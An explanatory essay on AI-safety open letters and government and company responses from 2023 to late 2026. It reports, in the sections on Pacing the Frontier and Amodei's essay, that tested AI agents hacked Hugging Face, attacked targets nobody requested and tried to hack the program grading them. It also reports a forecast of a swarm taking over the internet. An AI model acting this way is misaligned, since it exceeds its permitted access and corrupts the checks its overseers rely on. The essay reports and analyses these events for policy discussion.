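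The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that Sunak had pressed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. They also backed a scientific report on AI risks, which Bengio later chaired.

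It is easy to document that Sunak, Guterres and von der Leyen all cited the statement, but much harder to show that it caused a policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) claims that it "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in America and Britain. The organisers cite Sunak's post, a White House press secretary's answer to a question about the statement, and von der Leyen's speech. This evidence shows that leaders had noticed the statement, but doesn't show that they had changed a decision because of it.

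Several of the policies came before the one-sentence statement. Britain had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement referred to "existential threats", according to the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023). A week after the one-sentence statement, the Center for AI Safety cited an American research plan that mentioned existential risk as a sign of the White House's new attitude, but the White House had published the plan a week before the statement.

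The summit is the most plausible effect of the statement, because officials cited the warning when they announced the event. But members of the European Parliament had already called for such a summit in April, and Sunak wanted a leading role for Britain after Brexit. The statement probably made it easier to choose safety as the theme and harder for other governments to ridicule that choice. The center that organised the statement also had a more direct way to influence the summit, because it advised the British taskforce on the scientific sessions.

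### Letters in reply

On 7 June, BCS, the British professional body for computing, began collecting signatures for a reply. It published the letter on 18 July with more than 1,370 names, according to Fortune. The signers said that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* reports that Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, said the letter showed the British technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

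The number of names on the BCS letter cannot show what British computing experts thought, for the same reasons as with the pause letter. The BCS signers flatly denied the danger but said the benefits depended on good decisions, and many who signed the extinction statement would have agreed with the second claim. The two groups disagreed mainly about how bad the wrong decisions could be, and the BCS letter contained no argument about this.

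BCS had an interest too. Its signers wanted Britain to lead in setting professional standards for AI jobs, backed by a code of conduct, and BCS already awards professional qualifications in computing. Anyone who suspects Altman of wanting rules that suit OpenAI should be equally suspicious of BCS. In AI Magazine's *Chartered Institute for IT declare AI as a “force for good”*, BCS favoured regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology. That would have put more of the burden on the companies that use models and less on those that build them.

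More counter-letters appeared just before the Bletchley summit. Mozilla organised a statement arguing that open models and public scrutiny would make AI safer than tight control by a few companies. Yann LeCun of Meta signed it. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so its executives had as much commercial reason to sign it as OpenAI's had to sign the extinction statement. More than a hundred trade unions and campaign groups wrote to Sunak that the summit had shut out the workers and communities AI already affected and focused on remote dangers.

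Others had made the same charge about the extinction statement from the start. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about "the real harms" companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts complained that the government was focusing on speculative catastrophes rather than harm already happening, such as biased decisions.

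Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and the organisers had acknowledged present harms in their press release. The organisers also endorsed some of the critics' proposals, such as making developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. Liability would cover both a discriminatory hiring tool and a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon, so the organisers and their critics could have campaigned for it together.

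The critics' argument that warnings about extinction distract from present harms is stronger for officials than for the public. In a survey experiment, people who read about extinction did not become less worried about present harms. But a two-day summit has a limited agenda, and Sunak chose to spend most of it on the most advanced models. Europe is a counterexample, since von der Leyen quoted the statement while promoting a law whose main provisions dealt with harms such as discrimination and intrusive surveillance.

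Krueger, who proposed the sentence, told Canadian members of parliament that the world was still not taking the steps needed to prevent extinction. He urged immediate international action to slow or pause AI development, and suggested one way to stop the AI race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Krueger (2026) called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, which would stop the main work of the companies whose leaders had signed his sentence.

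## The 2025 calls for red lines and a ban on superintelligence

The executives who signed the 2023 sentence on extinction agreed that the danger deserved priority, but not on what to do about it. In the autumn of 2025, campaigners published two short texts that called for action. On 22 September, two nonprofits asked governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used to do. On 22 October, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task.

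### A letter with a deadline

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society released the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The signers urged governments to reach an agreement that was "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Few open letters set a deadline by which readers can judge them. Fifteen months was tight but not absurd, since the countries that banned landmines needed only fourteen, from October 1996 to December 1997. But those countries were banning a clearly defined weapon, and the largest military powers did not join.

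More than 300 people and 90 organisations have signed the call for red lines. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Jennifer Doudna also signed, though in 2019 she had preferred regulation to a moratorium on gene-edited babies. So did several prominent Chinese scientists and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large language models. No leading American laboratory signed as an organisation, but some of their senior staff signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

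They could all sign partly because the text doesn't define the lines. The organisers give examples, such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can switch off, but say the campaign endorses no specific list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Pachocki could therefore sign without knowing whether any line would stop a project at OpenAI. CeSIA director Charbel-Raphaël Segerie accepted soon after the launch that the next step was to push for concrete red lines.

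The organisers held six workshops in the first six months and report that the same six dangers came up each time, from help with making weapons of mass destruction to harm to children. This is agreement about topics, and people who agree that losing control of an AI system would be unacceptable can still disagree about which systems a company may not train.

In their answers to common questions, the organisers also set a less demanding goal than the one in the call itself. They suggest that by the end of 2026, either the General Assembly could take up a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers from willing countries could start talks on a binding treaty.

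### What governments had done by December 2026

The organisers had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a document setting out clear and verifiable red lines. At the Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned that "an experiment is being run on our own societies", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026).

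Governments came closest to answering the call with a joint statement on 21 September 2026, at the start of the next General Assembly. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and foreign ministers asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing models, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and bring states together when AI systems crossed certain thresholds. They took up the idea of a threshold but prohibited nothing and opened no negotiations. The 22 first signers came from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none came from the United States, China, Britain or France.

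The speeches that week showed how far apart the large powers were. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reports that Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI and President Macron of France asked for stronger controls, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common safeguards, but the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued against any new global governance. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted open-source models and warned against countries "banding together" in a technological clique. Earlier in the year the Red Lines organisers had named Vice President Vance among the leaders who supported binding international guardrails. Without the United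 States, an agreement could not bind most of the companies that build the strongest models, except when they sell abroad.

Britain offered a later date. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had said in September that he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and set out four "guardrails" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

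- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The first resembles one of the organisers' red lines, the duty to be able to shut a system down. The other three are mostly about disclosure and inspection. Burnham did not explain what would happen to a country or company that broke the compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he has put the international deal ahead of a dedicated British law. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a deal there would be worth more than the September statement and harder to get.

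The organisers' own examples of red lines had made uneven progress by early December 2026.

| Example of a red line | Nearest thing to it |
|---|---|
| No AI control over nuclear launches | The American and Chinese presidents agreed on this in 2024, before the call |
| No weapons that kill without human control | In November 2026 states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which may have no legal force |
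| No social scoring or mass surveillance | A UNESCO recommendation of 2021, which is not binding |
| No AI system that people cannot shut down | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms in November 2026 |
| No self-copying or self-improvement without human permission | Warnings, including Burnham's, but no agreement |

The four companies made their promise in the Paris Call, which Macron had launched. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the Red Lines call, complained that it lacked enforcement. About seven weeks before the deadline, CeSIA was still asking for what it had asked for in 2025. By early December governments had not reached the agreement the signers wanted, and on AI in general they had not met the lower bar either. The talks on autonomous weapons came closest.

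It is hard to tell how much the call contributed to even this modest movement. The organisers name eight governments and blocs that sent people to their workshops. Four of them (Canada, Denmark, Singapore and the EU) are represented on the September statement, but Norway and Finland, which led it, are not among the eight. A more obvious reason to act was that AI agents OpenAI was testing that summer had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the leaders mentioned AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Burnham attributed his alarm to talks with the heads of laboratories and with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The campaigners probably helped by getting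 diplomats used to the idea of a threshold, but the incidents and the executives seem to have done more to make it urgent.

### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in".

The ban would stay in place if either condition was unmet. The institute published a poll the same day in which 30 per cent of American adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If strong buy-in meant the support of three quarters of the public, that group could block superintelligence indefinitely, even if every scientist agreed it was safe. But the signers did not give a percentage, or say whose consensus and which public would count.

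The organisers wrote above the statement that it "aims to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, told TIME that people already held these views but did not feel free "to state their beliefs out loud". He thought superintelligence might be only a year or two away, and that only a widespread realisation that people did not want it would stop the companies. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had written to the heads of every major American developer without expecting them to sign. He wanted to "stigmatize the race" until the US government stepped in, he explained in CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*.

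After the 2023 pause letter, Tegmark said that publicity had been his main aim only once the six months it asked for were over. In 2025 he and Aguirre described their aim on the day of publication, so they could not have invented it later to cover a failure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, recalled people at the company saying that they had to "sell the public" on highly capable AI, or the public would not let them build it. His account suggests that the aim made sense.

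### Who signed, and who did not

The organisers wanted signers from both ends of American politics. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Other signers included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter; Paolo Benanti, the Pope's AI adviser; and Prince Harry. According to CBS News, the institute was trying to appeal to Trump's movement while his White House was loosening limits on AI. A week earlier, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering", as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported (the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher). Bannon was going against the administration he supports, so his signature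 is more informative than a Democrat's would be.

In 1955 Bertrand Russell also looked for signers who disagreed about politics, but nearly all of his were scientists describing what a bomb would do. Bannon's and Rice's signatures are evidence of what they want, and perhaps of what their followers want, but not of whether superintelligence can be controlled. They therefore bear on the statement's second condition, strong public support, rather than its first, scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely.

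The list grew quickly and then more slowly. TIME counted more than 700 names when the institute announced the statement, and Nolan (2025) reported more than 1,000 the same day in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. Soon afterwards the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counted 32,214 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

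The poll is better evidence of public opinion than the number of signatures. In it, 64 per cent of American adults said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That would be about 170 million people, roughly 2,500 times the number who had signed worldwide. Tegmark overstated the result when he announced that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". He apparently based this on the 5 per cent who chose fast, unregulated development, and counted everyone who gave another answer or was unsure as an opponent.

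The heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta were not on the list of signers at launch, according to a news summary on Stephen's Lighthouse, although Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had signed the 2023 pause letter. One serving OpenAI employee, the researcher Leo Gao, signed. Sam Altman describes OpenAI as a "superintelligence research company", so Gao was asking for a ban on his employer's stated purpose. Pachocki and other colleagues had signed the Red Lines call only a month before. People at the laboratories were willing to support limits that had not yet been defined, but almost none of them publicly supported the superintelligence ban. Gao's signature is therefore much stronger evidence of what he believes than Pachocki's is.

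### Could anyone enforce it?

The most developed criticism came from Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. According to Mowshowitz, Ball called the statement counterproductive and argued that if one country banned superintelligence, others would build it, so a real ban would need a worldwide body that could stop anyone from trying. Ball said this body would have almost unchecked power, and that few signers would endorse a text that spelled this out. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and described the statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

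One reply to Ball was that governments already ban unsafe technologies without any central power. National bans work for medicines because a dangerous drug mostly harms people in the country that approves it. The signers thought superintelligence might endanger everyone. If so, a single permissive country could undo the ban for all the others. But Ball's argument also depends on how many countries could build superintelligence. As long as only companies in the United States and China are close, the two governments could agree on mutual inspections, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons, without creating a world authority. As training gets cheaper, more governments would have to join, and Ball's worry becomes more serious.

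Ball also objected to the conditions. He would have stayed silent if the signers had asked for a permanent ban on superintelligence, like the ban on slavery, but he did not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until somebody proved superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Still, researchers may need to study very capable systems to learn how to control them, and the statement doesn't specify how close to superintelligence they may go. In 1974 Paul Berg and his co-signers dealt with the same difficulty by naming the experiments to postpone and letting the rest continue.

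Mowshowitz answered that the loudest opponents of a ban did not expect superintelligence for years, so by their own forecasts it would hardly affect them for now. This is a good answer to Krishnan, who doubted that superintelligence would arrive soon, but it is less useful to an official deciding which training run to forbid. Nobody knows in advance which run will produce superintelligence, so to be safe the official would have to stop companies some way short of it.

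Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. The history of the British factory laws supports both arguments. Parliament limited children's work in cotton mills in 1802 and again in 1819, but mill owners widely ignored the limits until an act of 1833 created inspectors. So a vague demand can lead to an effective law, but in this case only after thirty years of failed attempts. If the signers were right about the danger, there would not be that much time to get control of superintelligence.

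The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements as a first step, since people can work out a plan once they know that others care. This is reasonable, but it means nobody can later count the signatures as support for a particular plan. Stuart Russell, who signed, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But in the institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Moore called superintelligent machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary". A licensing scheme that satisfied Russell might therefore appal Moore.

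Aguirre proposed a plan in September 2026, asking every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that break the rules from its market. The last measure partly answers Ball, because a country can close its own market without a world authority. But it would not stop a company that kept its best model for its own use, or a government laboratory with nothing to sell.

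### Unions, churches and Bernie Sanders

In March 2026 a coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for keeping people in charge of AI. Most of the organisations that endorsed it do not work mainly on AI. They include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Both the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America signed.

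The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement, lists the declaration among its own projects and also appears as an endorser, as does Ekō, which had collected signatures for the statement. Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration repeats the statement's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. It is best understood as the institute's next step, aimed at groups that can mobilise members, which most of the professors and celebrities who signed the statement could not do.

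Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont brought the case for a pause and a ban to Congress in 2026, but his connection with the statement looks looser. He came to the subject through concern about jobs. In early October 2025, about two weeks before the statement, his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. He shares the signers' demand and their view that a few companies should not decide for everyone, but he would probably have reached both positions without their influence.

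In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed national safeguards. Like the ban the 2025 signers wanted, the halt would end once others had met a condition. It would be much easier to enforce, because inspectors can see a building site but nobody can tell whether a model is about to become superintelligent. However, it would slow the medical and scientific tools that many of the 2025 signers said they wanted, and companies could still train more powerful models in their existing data centres.

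## The 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement and what the companies did next

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development, in case they are needed. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Another 37 people had signed by the next day. The request was milder than the call for a ban on superintelligence nine months earlier, in 2025, which almost nobody at a leading laboratory signed.

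### An option to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. It warns that AI abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. People might want to buy time, but any company or country that slows down alone would fall behind its competitors, and nobody knows how to slow everyone at once. The statement therefore asks the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

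The statement does not list the tools. Countries would need at least a rule about what counts as too fast, a way to check that others are following it, and someone with the authority to respond to violations. Checking is probably the hardest. In 1963 the superpowers banned the nuclear tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. Outsiders can see a large data centre from space, but they can't see whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Automated research makes checking even harder. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter suggested limiting the computation in a single training run, but a company whose AI agents make progress through thousands of small experiments might never reach such a limit.

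The first twenty names on the statement's site include Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and five of Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Earlier that year staff had signed letters against their managers' wishes, and about half of the early signers of one letter had hidden their names. This time managers signed too, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the text. Employees of those two companies risked almost nothing by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up.

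The senior signers could have done more than sign. A chief scientist who thinks automated research is moving too fast can slow it, at least a little, in his own laboratory. But the statement's only request was to the government, so its signers made no commitment that they could break.

### What the signers wrote

Seventy-six signers added comments in a personal capacity, and their views varied widely. Someone could want the option to slow down whether they hoped to use it immediately or expected never to need it. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the 2025 call for a ban, described a "deadly race" and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". Zhao was much vaguer, saying that AI development should be responsible and thoughtful. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that would make misuse and misalignment more dangerous, and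 worried that safety work might not keep up. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, saw American support for the effort as a matter of survival for free countries.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave the reason that best fits the theory. He signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". After 28 July, Pachocki knew that Zhao and Amodei also wanted a way to slow everyone down, and they knew that he knew. But none of them had promised to use it if the others did, so each could still expect the others to race. Schulman seems to have noticed this problem, because he added that he would like laboratories to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

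The site publishes only signers' comments, so it doesn't show why their colleagues did not sign. Some may have found the text too weak, as Eliezer Yudkowsky found the 2023 pause letter, some may have distrusted any role for the US government, and others may never have seen it. The companies also employ many people who do not work on AI, so the total of 1,171 doesn't show what share of AI researchers agreed.

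The signers may have been reacting to a recent accident as much as to predicted risks. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) linked the petition to the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents earlier that summer. If the signers were reacting to the hack, people at competing companies were already alarmed, and the statement let them say so together.

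### Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that a few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei took his title from the July statement and linked to it, but he gave two other reasons for changing his mind.

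One was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Readers can check this forecast by September 2027, but a year without such a takeover would not quite refute it, because he said only that a swarm "could" do this.

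Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

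Anthropic committed only to the first, and Amodei asked governments to make other companies match it. He wrote that the companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, but that pacing does not mean halting training and that progress "will still seem fast". He did not specify a rate or a date.

He also dismissed the earlier calls for a pause. He argued that in 2023 nobody could have said what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but the 2023 signers also wanted governments to start tracking large training runs and building regulators, and his argument doesn't apply to that. In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement complaining that such tools did not exist.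 If governments had started in 2023, they might have built some of them by then, however weak the models were.

### The limit set by China

Amodei wrote that the second step, slowing down within democracies, is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", above all China. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them.

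Without China's cooperation, American companies can gain only as much time for safety work as their lead over Chinese companies. Suppose an American company would reach some dangerous level of ability in January 2028, and a Chinese company would reach it six months later. If the American company takes until July, it gains six months of safety work and gives up only its lead. If it takes any longer, a company that has done none of the extra safety work gets there first. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". If the lead is only a few months, the second step can't provide that, and his plan depends on the third step, which he considers the hardest.

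Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a few months of research is the wrong way to measure the American lead. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI systems do more of the research, computing power provides extra researchers and experiments, so a country that has slowed down can speed up again quickly. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies compete, but if four companies shared the American total equally, each would still have 2.25 times as much as a pooled Chinese project. A more serious objection is that export controls on chips might fail, which would remove the advantage itself. Parrack's case is persuasive for a slowdown of a few months but weaker for one of two years, because China could build or buy many more chips in that time.

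### Nine hours of endorsements

Elon Musk, who now runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 that "we need to pace the frontier". It also reports that at seven in the evening Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but added that the details "need working through". Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

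Altman went furthest, promising that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction without committing to anything.

Still, each of the four men now knew from the endorsements that the others publicly accepted slower progress, whereas the 2023 statement on extinction had shown only that they feared the consequences of fast progress. That removed one reason to race, but they had not agreed on a date, a speed, or a way to detect cheating.

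In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a frequent critic of technology executives' manifestos, noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. He granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but he did not want companies to police themselves.

Whether a slowdown helps the leading company depends on its design. Under the 2023 proposal, everyone would have stopped at GPT-4's level, and rivals could have caught up with OpenAI. A common speed limit keeps the leader ahead for longer. If every company halves its speed, a rival six months behind needs a year to reach where the leader is today. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also makes the leader's support weak evidence that it is sacrificing anything.

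### Washington's answer

President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. David Sacks, who had been his AI adviser until March and now chaired his council of science advisers, replied at more length that night. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and do so. Because they were the frontier, he wrote, the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". But he said they should stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability. If they did not slow down on their own, he would conclude that the essay had been a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

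A company's decision not to slow down alone is weak evidence that it is insincere. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere company would slow down alone 10 per cent of the time and an insincere one 1 per cent of the time. If the company does not slow down, the reader's probability that it is sincere should fall only from 50 to about 48 per cent. In the three-firm example, even sincere firms race when they are unsure of each other.

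Sacks had a better point about the exemption. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but each can decide on its own to slow down. They can also do safety research together. Since 1984, companies that register a joint research venture have faced ordinary rather than triple damages in antitrust cases. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

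A joint limit on the speed of progress is different because it closely resembles an agreement to restrict output. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a suit filed by 21 September accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly to the detriment of paying subscribers. Courts do not usually treat similar behaviour as proof of an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need more evidence than four public statements made on the same Saturday. But the suit supports Amodei's claim that the law makes some forms of coordination difficult.

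The White House produced its own document on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord between Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

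In the accord, the companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, a looser version of Amodei's first step. The accord includes no international effort of the kind the July signers had requested, and six days before it a White House adviser had argued against new global governance at the UN. The US government may have been unable as well as unwilling to pursue such an effort. Leicht and Singer (2026) warned in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, could not keep up with AI.

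### What the companies did by December

| Act | What it cost | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Altman says OpenAI will not go public in 2026 | Possibly a great deal, if investors would have paid a high price | He gave the interview the day before the essay |
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse the essay | Nothing at the time, then a lawsuit | The essay |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | Little, since it is voluntary | The White House, after the summer's incidents and the essay |
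| Anthropic admits evaluators from METR | Little money, but a risk of unwelcome findings | The essay, by Anthropic's own account |
| Reported delays of 11 days at OpenAI and six weeks at Anthropic | Some lost time, if the reports are right | Unclear |
| Anthropic and OpenAI release new models in November | Nothing | Ordinary competition |

Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Waiting to go public is the largest apparent sacrifice on the list. He gave the interview before the essay came out, so he was not responding to it, though he may have known it was coming. He may also have had other reasons to wait. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, and a company that is losing gets less for its shares. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei called for prudence. Public shareholders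 will not necessarily make it race, since they will have almost no control over it, but it passed up a sacrifice that its main rival claimed to be making.

### Evaluators in the building

Anthropic kept its one firm promise within five weeks. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The update mentioned the essay and the White House accord. The essay came first, so the accord cannot have prompted the promise, though it may have made it harder to drop. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks.

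The arrangement extended an existing relationship. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. Six people inside the company can notice things that a questionnaire doesn't cover.

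Sacks questioned METR's independence. METR's reports of 5 November are the best evidence on that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published this ten days after the company filed to go public. If METR is right, the automated research that the July signers warned about was already close.

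The arrangement also has clear limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) set out to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it.

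Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, because the best evidence that AI research is accelerating would probably show rivals how to accelerate theirs. But removing it leaves readers with METR's conclusions and little means of checking them.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station in banks. Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, but they report to an agency that can order a bank to change, whereas METR is embedded by invitation and can only publish. Supervisors with far more power than METR were working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 crisis. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which is itself discussing a role as an evaluator, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

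### New models in November

On 9 November, ten weeks after METR published its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and announced Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and judged the score to be ahead of the earlier trend.

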